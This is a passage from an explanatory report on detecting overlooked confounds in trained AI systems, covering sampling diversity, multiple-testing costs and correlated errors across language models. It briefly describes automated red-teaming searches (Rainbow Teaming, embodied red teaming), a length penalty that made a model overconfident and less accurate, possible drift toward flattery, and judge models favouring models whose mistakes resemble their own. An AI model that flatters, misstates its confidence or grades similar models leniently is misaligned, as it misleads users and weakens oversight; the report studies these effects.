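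Sparse autoencoders also start from a model's internal activity. They break it down into many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. He and colleagues mention recent studies that apply sparse autoencoders to reward models. The method's main attraction is that it can find features that aren't on a designer's list.

But a designer who wants to randomize a factor in a simulator has to know what the factor is. A cluster is identified only by a number, and a sparse-autoencoder feature only by the inputs that activate it. Someone has to name what the examples have in common, and if a language model does this, its text prior influences the answer again. This is probably easier than naming a confound from a description, since the examples are already grouped, but a familiar label may still hide an unfamiliar cause. The designer can check a label by editing inputs to add or remove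 what it describes, as He and colleagues do.

A more serious limitation is that methods that rely on a model's mistakes don't work when the model makes too few. Ravuru and Srivastava left the train-twice method out of their comparison on CivilComments because BERT got only about 3% of examples wrong, too few for the method. The CoinRun agents made no mistakes in training that would have revealed their shortcut. If an agent had separate internal features for the coin and the end of the level, they would nearly always have been active together. UNMASK's statistical tests would also fail, because they require a pattern that varies.

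Editing inputs can test variations that are missing from the data. Arcuschin and colleagues can add Spanish to a CV even if no CV in the data mentions it, just as Langosco and colleagues could move the coin. But someone has to think of Spanish or the coin's position first, so a designer still relies on proposals, perhaps from a prompt that asks for unusual answers.

### What a longer list costs

Proposing more candidates can widen coverage, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 50 of 1,000 candidates with no real effect would pass. The Bonferroni correction, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, divides the threshold by the number of candidates. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, but it also makes real biases harder to detect.

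For McNemar's test, the number of pairs needed is approximately

n = (z + 0.84)² ψ / Δ²,

where Δ is the size of the effect, ψ is the proportion of pairs in which the decision changes, z is the number of standard errors that the threshold demands, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If decisions change in 20% of pairs, the formula gives these figures:

| Candidates | Threshold | Smallest detectable effect with 1,336 pairs | Pairs needed to detect a 4-point effect | Total pairs for all candidates |
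|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.4 points | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 0.0017 | 4.9 points | 2,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 6.0 points | 3,000 | 3 million |

The threshold for 1,000 candidates is 33 times as strict as for 30, but each candidate needs only 50% more pairs. Most of the extra work comes from the number of candidates, since every pair requires an edit and two decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues cut the work by about a third by stopping early when a result was already clear or had become very unlikely.

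If the amount of data is fixed, testing a longer list of suggested confounds means that small effects go undetected. The hiring data contained 1,336 CVs, so a longer list would have raised the smallest detectable effect from 4.9 points to 6.0. The biases the system found averaged only 3.4 points, which it could detect because decisions often changed in fewer than 20% of pairs. A designer who asks for more suggestions might therefore add an obscure confound to her list and miss a common one that she would otherwise have detected.

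An appendix experiment suggests that the system leaves some real effects unreported. To see whether the wording of the edits mattered, Arcuschin and colleagues retested nine hiring concepts on Gemma 3 12B without their usual filters. On average, the four concepts that the system had reported for at least some models changed acceptance by 1.6 points, and the five it had not reported, including willingness to relocate, changed it by 2.0 points. The system may have dropped some of those five earlier because the models cited them openly. Still, a concept's absence from the results is weak evidence that it has no effect.

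Ravuru and Srivastava use a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the candidates that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. If 30 out of 1,000 candidates pass, the effective threshold is 0.0015, close to the Bonferroni threshold for a list of 30. One or two of the 30 are likely to be false, but a designer can usually tolerate one or two irrelevant factors. She can also shorten the list with a quick test and then correct only for the candidates that remain, provided that she tests them on new data.

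### When correcting one bias strengthens another

So far, the cost of leaving a confound off the list has been that the system may go on relying on it. It can be worse than that, because correcting the biases on the list may make the system rely more on one that isn't. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with length. Reward models tend to prefer long answers, so developers often subtract a penalty for each word or word fragment (token). Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the reward

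R − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

where R is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used three values of λ and repeated the training four times with each.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strong penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. But the model also became more confident and much less accurate, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused these changes.

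The standard theory of this kind of training explains how a penalty on one feature can change another. The ideal trained model gives an answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward/β),

where β controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. If λ increases slightly, the average of any other feature c, such as stated confidence, changes at the rate

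−Cov(c, number of tokens) / (100β),

where the covariance is taken over the model's own answers to the same question. If confident answers tend to be shorter, perhaps because they leave out caveats, the covariance is negative and a length penalty raises confidence. Nothing in the formula depends on whether anyone has named c.

Such correlations are common. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore also encourage flattery, though they found no significant increase in flattery in their experiment.

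The covariance in the formula comes from the trained model's own answers, whereas developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed set, even one that uses the true quality of every answer, can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the problem to another feature. They construct four starting models for which everything about the fixed set is identical, but the same correction succeeds with one and causes different side effects or failures with the others. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed without another replacing it.

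They also prove that a developer can tell these outcomes apart by measuring the true quality of the model's answers after training, along with the other features that might have changed. In practice, this requires another list, this time of features to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and they acknowledge that a good result rules out substitution only among the features measured. If the designer and the auditor both leave out a feature, each correction could strengthen that feature without anyone noticing, unless the change also lowers something they measure directly, such as factual accuracy.

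## Repeated sampling, reworded prompts and adversarial prompts

A language model's answers vary, so a designer can ask the same question many times and keep every new confound. Suppose a confound appears in a single answer with probability q, and the answers are independent of one another. The chance that it appears in at least one of k answers is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

The number of answers she needs grows quickly as q falls:

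| Chance of appearing in one answer (q) | Answers for a 50% chance | Answers for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 |
| 0 | never | never |

Suppose the four obscure confounds in the ten-confound example have chances of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0 of appearing in any one answer, instead of 0.1 each. On average, ten answers would reveal 0.8 of them, a hundred answers 1.7, and a thousand answers 2.6. Each tenfold increase in the number of answers adds about one confound, but the fourth never appears because its chance is zero.

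In principle q is never zero, because a model gives every next token some probability. But many users sample with top-p, a setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If every way of phrasing a confound needs a discarded token, the model will never name it.

Independent sampling also wastes samples on repeated answers. *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) builds on arithmetic sampling, which avoids some of these repeats. Arithmetic sampling can be pictured as a circle on which each possible answer has an arc as long as its probability. It picks evenly spaced points on the circle, whereas independent sampling picks random points, which may fall close together. An answer with probability 0.001 is therefore certain to appear among 1,000 arithmetic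 samples, but 1,000 independent samples would include it only 63% of the time. Sato tested the method with small models on questions that 100 people had answered, such as what people do before leaving for work. With three samples per question, even spacing raised coverage of the human answers by 2 to 4 percentage points. However, the guarantee applies only to one exact wording of an answer, and a confound has many wordings scattered around the circle.

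A designer might stop sampling once the model produces no new confounds. If another 1,000 answers contain none, she can be fairly sure that the unseen ones have a combined chance of less than 0.3% of appearing in an answer, since 0.997^1000 is about 5%. But there could be one unseen confound or fifty, and their rarity in the model's answers doesn't make them harmless.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

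How much repeated sampling can help depends on how concentrated a model's answers are. A model's *modal answer* is the one it gives most often to a prompt, and its rare answers form the *tail*.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots. They asked more than 70 language models 100 of these questions, collected 50 answers per model to each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Like Terwiesch and colleagues with product ideas, they converted the answers into vectors and measured cosine similarity. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for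 a social media page. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

For comparison, answers to different questions had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this is too low a baseline, because any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and probably a style and length. A better baseline is a pair of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data by having a language model label the idea in each answer and, separately, by grouping the vectors into clusters.

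| Pairs of answers to the same question | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, by a language model's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by clusters of vectors | 61% | 32% |

The figures in the top row come from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and they were at least as high without it. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 similarity threshold, so passing it does not prove that two answers share an idea. The full set of pairs passes it two to three times as often, so the answers do converge, but less than the original comparison implied.

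Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors in 750 answers about time that they collected from 15 mostly newer models. "River" appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in only 13.6%. They found 37 different comparisons in all, many of them rare, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, "river" appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Both groups therefore found one dominant metaphor but disagree about the less common ones.

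Much of the tail came from five of the fifteen models, which sometimes replied with a list of several metaphors. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 appeared only in these lists. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. So the models could produce the alternatives but seldom gave one as their only answer. A designer should therefore ask for a list of confounds rather than the single most likely one. Confounds are usually proposed in lists anyway, so similarity figures for single answers may understate the range of the proposals.

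The dispute is partly about remedies. In one passage, Jiang and colleagues call for solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that Jiang's team had tried a different sampling method but not different prompts. Another version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious. It presents training as one part of a broader solution and describes the similarity between answers to different questions as a reference for scale rather than a matched baseline.

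### No human answers to compare

Neither study includes human answers to the same questions, which matters because the river is also one of the oldest and most common human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues trace it back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. The models have reproduced human habits if 80% of people would also choose a river, but they are much narrower than people if only 30% would. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

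Other studies do compare models with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were more alike than people's. The product-idea study found the same. Models are therefore likely to be more repetitive than groups of people on many tasks.

But repetition doesn't show whether models and people overlook the same confounds. Suppose a model names lighting in 80% of its answers about a robot. The model adds little if most designers also name lighting, but it would add a confound to nearly every designer's list if most designers think only of friction. Littlewood and Miller's formula for joint failures accounts for this with the covariance between the designer's chance of missing each confound and the model's. The similarity among the models' answers can't be used to estimate the designer's chances. To measure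 the covariance, an experimenter would need human and model answers to the same question, and would have to check which ideas were rare in both.

### Narrower than the training text

Some of the concentration arises after a model has learned from text, when developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this training narrows the range of answers because people prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they found that raters tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a text-trained model assigned it a higher probability.

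They describe the reward as true quality plus α × log(original probability), where α measures the preference for familiar text and the original probability is the one that the model learned from text. The theory behind the length-penalty results then gives a trained model whose probabilities are proportional to

(original probability)^γ × exp(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two text-trained models. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common.

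Suppose a text-trained model names lighting in 50% of its answers, friction in 49.5% and table height in 0.5%, and raters consider all three equally good. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and further training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Lighting and friction barely change, but table height falls to 0.005%. A designer would then need about 13,700 answers, up from 139, for an even chance of seeing table height at least once.

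Other experiments also show that part of the narrowing happens after the text stage. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restored some layers of three models, including six layers of one Llama model, to their state before the further training. The answers became more varied, and their quality stayed high. In *The Price of Format* (2025), Yun, An and colleagues found that the formatting of a conversation also affects how varied the answers are. They asked a model for 1,024 random news headlines. With the plain instruction, the headlines covered sport, health, politics and other subjects, but with the usual chat formatting, nearly all were about science.

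A model's everyday answers can therefore be narrower than its text prior. People may have written about a confound that never appears in those answers, and a different prompt may lead the model to mention it.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the next token. If the model sampled a whole answer in one step, a temperature of 2 would exactly undo the squaring in the example. But a real model samples one token at a time from tens of thousands, most of which would spoil the answer, and a higher temperature makes those tokens more likely.

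*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found two obstacles to sampling unusual but sensible tokens in 14 models. First, these tokens do not reliably rank above nonsensical ones, so no cutoff can keep all the sensible tokens and exclude the rest. Second, the probabilities fall steeply after the first few tokens and then level off into a long tail. Raising the temperature moves probability into this tail, but most of it goes to the many nonsensical tokens there. Larger models did only slightly better.

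These losses multiply over the length of an answer. Under simplifying assumptions, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if nearly all of a model's answers must be valid, diversity is at most about 2^−m, where m is the number of steps at which more than one valid token is available. Diversity here means the effective number of valid answers the model gives, as a share of all valid answers. With ten such steps, the model would effectively use at most about 0.1% of the valid answers, whatever the temperature.

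They also tried an idealized filter that limited the model to tokens already judged valid, but only for the first two tokens of an answer. Average diversity, measured with vectors, rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff. Valid alternatives were available, but ordinary sampling could not separate them from invalid ones.

A designer can use a higher temperature than someone who wants a publishable story, because she can delete nonsense from a list of confounds in seconds. She can keep raising the temperature until the answers become a nuisance to read. She has more trouble recognizing a plausible factor that makes no difference to the robot.

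### Asking for probabilities

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model may be able to describe a range of answers that it cannot produce by sampling. Verbalized sampling takes advantage of this difference. The user asks for several answers instead of one, say five, with a probability for each. She can also ask for unlikely answers, such as ones with probabilities below 0.10.

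Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this on poems, stories and jokes with models from 2024 and 2025. The method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request and recovered about two-thirds of the diversity of the text-trained model. The gains were larger for more capable models. Lowering the probability threshold increased diversity further, so a designer has some control over how unusual the proposals are. Long lists reduced quality, so the researchers split large requests into several calls.

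In their experiment with American states, direct requests for a state repeatedly produced California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with a probability for each and averaged ten trials, the probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appeared in a large collection of training text.

Verbalized sampling corrects for changes made after pretraining, but not for how rarely the pretraining text mentions a confound. In the table-height example, it might bring the probability back from 0.005% to about 0.5%, so that a designer needs hundreds of answers rather than thousands. If people rarely write about table height, though, a model that reproduces the text faithfully will rarely mention it either.

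A designer can also divide the possible answers into groups and sample from each. *SimpleStrat* uses this approach, called stratification, and reports up to five times the coverage on questions with many correct answers. For a robot, the groups might be sensors, motors, objects, people and the data collection method. Assigning topics, which made research proposals more varied in *IdeaTaste*, is a similar approach. But someone has to name the groups, and the fault-tree experiments showed how easily people overlook a missing branch. If a model proposes the groups, its text prior influences which ones it leaves out.

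*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, however, reports that changing either the prompt or the sampling was not enough to restore variety in book reviews and computer code. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* warns that methods designed to produce a few varied answers start repeating themselves in a long search. A method that makes five poems more varied may therefore not do the same for a designer who wants hundreds of candidates.

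### Five ways to ask for a metaphor

In their reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues tested rewording directly by asking 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain request and five alternatives. One alternative added the word "creative", another asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and a third told the model to draw inspiration from an unexpected field. The "poet" version told the model to write as a poet known for startling images. The last told it to consider what most language models would write and choose something else. Each model answered each version 50 times per topic.

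All five alternatives made the answers more varied, as measured by their vectors. The poet version had the largest effect. For the combined answers from all the models, a measure of how many independent directions the vectors spread across rose from 43.7 to 120.2.

The ideas changed much less. A language model labelled the answers by main idea. Among those it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 0.48 to about 0.35 under the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose from 3.34 to 3.99 for the poet and 3.97 for the instruction to avoid typical answers. Neither increase was statistically significant. The labeller also failed to classify 39–45% of the answers to these prompts, compared with 20% for the plain request. Some of those unclassified answers could contain new ideas, or they could express old ones obscurely.

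Reducing the modal answer's share makes very rare ideas only a little easier to sample. If the modal answer falls from 48% to 35%, the other answers together rise from 52% to 65%. If each rises in proportion, its probability grows by a factor of 1.25, and an idea with q = 0.001 needs about 555 samples for an even chance of appearing, down from 693. Even if the modal answer were removed completely, the idea would need about 360.

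Removing answers with a combined share s multiplies the probability of each remaining answer by 1/(1 − s). If the removed answers have a combined share of 90%, a rare answer becomes ten times as likely, so 69 samples are enough instead of 693. A designer therefore has to exclude most of the model's common proposals, not only the most common one.

### Prompts that assume the list is wrong

Telling a model to avoid what most models would write is a mild form of adversarial prompting, which asks a model to work against an expected answer. It requires the model to predict its own usual answers correctly, and it excludes those answers rather than the designer's. The designer can do better by supplying her own list of confounds and asking what is missing. If she then adds the useful replies to the list and asks again, each round excludes more of the common answers. She should also keep the list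 from an ordinary prompt, because a model that avoids obvious answers will also leave out obvious confounds that matter.

Another approach is to tell the model that the fix has failed and ask it to explain why. This is similar to a premortem, an exercise popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has already failed, and everyone writes down possible reasons. For example, the prompt might describe a robot that passed every test in simulation after its designers varied the lighting, textures and friction, but then failed in a real kitchen.

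This prompt could help for two reasons. It excludes the usual suggestions by stating that the designers have already dealt with them. It may also lead the model to draw on a different kind of text. A question about what to randomize resembles the methods section of a robotics paper, which lists the factors roboticists usually vary, whereas a description of an unexplained failure resembles an accident report or a paper about a shortcut, where the rulers, hospitals and coins appear.

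The model might also attribute the failure to the ranges instead of naming a new factor, which is easy to miss. For example, it might explain that the real kitchen was darker than any simulated one. That may be true, and the range may be worth fixing, but the answer adds no new factor to the list. Because the prompt presents the failure as a fact, the model will produce a reason whether or not anything is wrong.

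Two prompts described earlier come close to this approach: the question about where the mouse in the maze would fail to generalize, and Arcuschin and colleagues' instruction to o3 to imagine a malicious or biased person. Neither experiment compared its prompt with a neutral one, so the adversarial wording may have made no difference.

### Searches that reward novelty

A program can automate the repeated exclusion by keeping the proposals found so far, asking a language model for variations, and retaining those that are both new and effective. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024 for finding prompts that a chatbot handles badly, organizes this search with a grid. One axis might be the kind of risk and the other the style of the prompt. The program adds a new prompt to a cell if the cell is empty or if the prompt exposes the weakness more clearly than the one already there. Because the program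 tries to fill the whole grid, it has to find different kinds of prompts rather than many versions of one that worked.

The share of filled cells measures coverage only along the axes someone chose for the grid. In CoinRun, a grid of backgrounds and obstacle frequencies could be full while every level still had the coin at the right-hand end. *PRISM* (2026) makes the related point that such searches, in general, get their variety from the prompts, sampling methods, archives and outside evaluators rather than from the language model.

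Embodied red teaming, also from 2024, applies automatic search to robots that follow written instructions. A model that processes images and text proposes varied instructions for a scene, and the researchers check which ones the robot fails to carry out. This could reveal that a robot depends on a particular phrasing, for example if it succeeds when told to "pick up the can" but fails when told to "lift the can off the table". Because the method varies only the instructions, it would not reveal that the robot depends on the table's height unless someone extended the search to the scene.

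The metaphor experiments suggest that a search would work badly if it dropped the grid and rewarded any proposal whose vector is far from the earlier ones. If it rejected proposals with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates, it would discard many new ideas, since 20–32% of pairs with different ideas are that close. It would also reward new wording. The poet prompt nearly tripled the variety of the answers by a vector measure, but the number of ideas did not clearly increase. A search for confounds would do better to check whether two proposals call for the same change to the training. For example, "dim bulbs" and "evening shadows" may both mean varying the lighting, while "table height" and "table colour" need different changes despite their similar wording.

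### Rare proposals and useful ones

A method can find very rare answers without finding any that matter. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured variety and quality together. They asked 18 models for 50 answers to open-ended questions, added up the quality scores of the distinct answers, and divided by the highest total that 50 answers could earn. On a set of real users' questions, the best single model scored only 23.8%, though choosing a different model for each question could raise this.

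That best model was one of the smallest, with a billion parameters. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50 on average, compared with 27.8 for a model picked at random for each question. But its answers were worse on average, with a quality score of 3.0 compared with 3.7. It came out best because it produced so many different answers. A designer would have had to sort through many weak ones.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many proposals are both useful and new to her. Suppose 20% of a model's ordinary proposals are confounds that matter, but she has already thought of nine-tenths of those. Then only 2% of the proposals help her. An adversarial prompt that produces nothing already on her list is better than the ordinary prompt if more than 2% of its proposals matter, provided she can test the extra candidates.

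None of the experiments on metaphors, stories or states measured this percentage, because none had a list of answers that mattered for a trained system. The table-height test proposed earlier for robot arms could supply one. The experimenter would give the model a plain question, a request for probabilities, or a description of a failure to explain, and count the irrelevant factors that each version produced. If the model named table height in 1 of 1,000 answers to the plain question and 20 of 1,000 after reading about a failure, the number of answers needed for an even chance of seeing it at least once would fall from 693 to 35.

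## Asking several models instead of one

A confound that almost never appears in one model's answers may be common in another's. Suppose two obscure confounds matter in a task. One appears in 10% of model A's answers and the other in 0.1%, while for model B these figures are reversed. Twenty answers from A will include 0.9 of the two confounds on average, while ten answers from each model will include 1.3. But if each confound appears equally often in both models' answers, splitting the twenty answers between them makes no difference. A designer choosing a second model therefore needs to know how often that model misses the confounds that the first one misses.

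### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. *Error consistency*, a measure from research on image classifiers, corrects for this. If two independent models are right on shares a₁ and a₂ of the questions, they will be right together or wrong together on a share

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

If the share in the data is c_obs, the error consistency is

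k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. A negative value means they tend to fail on different questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that a model gives to each option, not only its top choice.

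Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each puts all its probability on one option per question. Each model is right on 80 questions. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10. The table compares two cases that differ only in how often the models choose the same wrong option.

| | Same wrong option on 8 of the 10 | Same wrong option on none |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with the same answer | 78% | 70% |
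| Share expected from independent models | 65% | 65% |
| Error consistency | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CAPA | 0.37 | 0.13 |

When the task is to list confounds, CAPA gives the same result as error consistency, because there is only one way to omit a confound and so no different wrong answers to distinguish. In the ten-confound example, the designer and the model with her profile both name or both miss 82% of the confounds, compared with 51% for independent proposers, so k is 0.63. For the designer and the auditor with different weaknesses, k is −0.08.

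Without a complete list of confounds, a designer can't calculate k for a real task. Most researchers have measured similarity on exam questions instead.

### Accurate models make similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained further to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggests that harder questions explain little of the trend, and that using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

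Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in answers from two public leaderboards. On the HELM leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

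Choosing a model from another company only slightly reduced how often two models agreed on a wrong answer. On HELM, agreement was 2 percentage points higher when the models shared a developer and about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared architecture 8, but average pairs with neither in common still agreed on about 40% of their joint errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

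Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would probably converge on them too. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong, accurate models will give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues' figure also doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question, which matters more for lists. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine language models that classified 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

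n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation ρ, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 2.6, independent votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) explains more generally why adding correlated models can stop reducing errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

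These figures apply to votes, and merging lists is more forgiving. If two proposers each miss a share m of the confounds and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a share

m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m at 42% and ρ at 0.39, this comes to 27%. The second proposer would name about 1.5 of the 4.2 confounds that the first one missed, compared with 0.9 for the model with the designer's profile and 2.4 for an independent proposer. A second list can therefore still be useful when the correlation is too high for a vote to work.

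### Second models as judges and teachers

A designer might also ask a second model to remove the weak entries from the first one's list, but an experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests a problem with this. They had 39 models answer exam questions in their own words, and nine judge models decided whether each answer was right without seeing the correct one. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity.

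Some of that correlation arises because accurate judges resemble accurate models. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own developer or family, because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself. If the same thing happens with confounds, a similar model used as a judge will approve the familiar entries and may reject the unusual ones that the designer most needs.

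In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been trained on the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, more than three percentage points above that of the smaller models. The more similar the two models' mistakes had been on a task, the less the larger model improved (r = −0.85, or −0.35 with the gap in accuracy held constant).

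Goel and colleagues also trained the larger models on the correct answers to see where the gains came from. On questions that the models trained this way still got wrong but the small teacher got right, the students trained by that teacher answered correctly 42% of the time. A weaker model can evidently have knowledge that a stronger one lacks, even after the stronger one has trained on correct answers. However, these results are correlations on questions with fixed answers, and Goel and colleagues say the results don't establish that similarity causes the effects.

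### Three forecasters and the same surprises

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, and an error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no). The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise", worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. (The formula for judges gives 1.2.)

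This correlation is a poor measure of shared thinking, because all the forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcome. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters know nothing, and each answers 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If half the events happen, the outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each error and the noise contributes 0.01. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though their forecasts are independent.

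Spiro repeated the analysis after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training and found a correlation of 0.78, but this addresses a different problem. It would be better to calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which would give zero for the two ignorant forecasters.

The comparison with people has the same weakness. Spiro writes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but this range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, not from the 568 questions. People who answered those questions would have faced the same surprises, so their errors might also correlate highly by this measure.

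Spiro also found that, on questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, the models and the Metaculus community overestimated the probability of events in much the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Both overestimated the probability of technology events by 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training text. But both averages also depend on the same outcomes. If few of the technologies in the questions arrived on time, anyone who gave them a reasonable chance would seem to have overestimated them. With only five subjects, the correlation was not quite statistically significant, and for later questions it was −0.28.

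The Metaculus community was much more accurate than any of the models, with a mean squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. Its users could follow the news while a question was open, but the models were given only the question's title and background. The community's advantage may therefore have come more from extra evidence than from a different way of thinking.

### Coverage with eighteen models

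Exam questions and forecasts don't require anyone to produce a list. Liu and colleagues, whose score for sets of answers combines variety and quality, come closer to a designer's problem. For 92 open-ended questions, they measured how this score grew with the number of answers. In the table, 200 different and excellent answers would count as 100%:

| Number of answers | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
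| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 16.5% |
| 200 | 26.1% | 24.8% |

If every answer from Llama had been new and as good as a typical first answer, 200 answers would have scored about 76%. Because answers repeated and their quality fell, the actual score was a third of that. Still, the second hundred answers added about 60% as much as the first hundred, so Llama had not run out of useful answers.

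Different models were best for different questions. Liu and colleagues called a model dominant on a question if it scored at least 5% higher than every other model. In one large set of users' questions, 30% had no dominant model, and more than five models were each dominant on at least 5% of the questions. The researchers then trained a router, a program that predicts the best model from the question alone. Each method in the table produced 50 answers per question.

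| Choice of model | Score |
|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 18.1% |
| The best model overall for every question | 23.8% |
| The router's choice for each question | 26.3% |
| The best model for each question | 33.0% |
| The best pair for each question, 25 answers each | 35.8% |

The last two rows are upper limits, because Liu and colleagues made those choices after scoring every model's answers. The router found the best model for only 24% of the questions and gained 2.5 points. Asking the best overall model for all possible answers instead of one at a time raised the score more, from 18.5% to 23.8%. Asking GPT-4o for a probability with each answer, a version of verbalized sampling, lowered its score with 200 answers from 24.8% to 19.6%.

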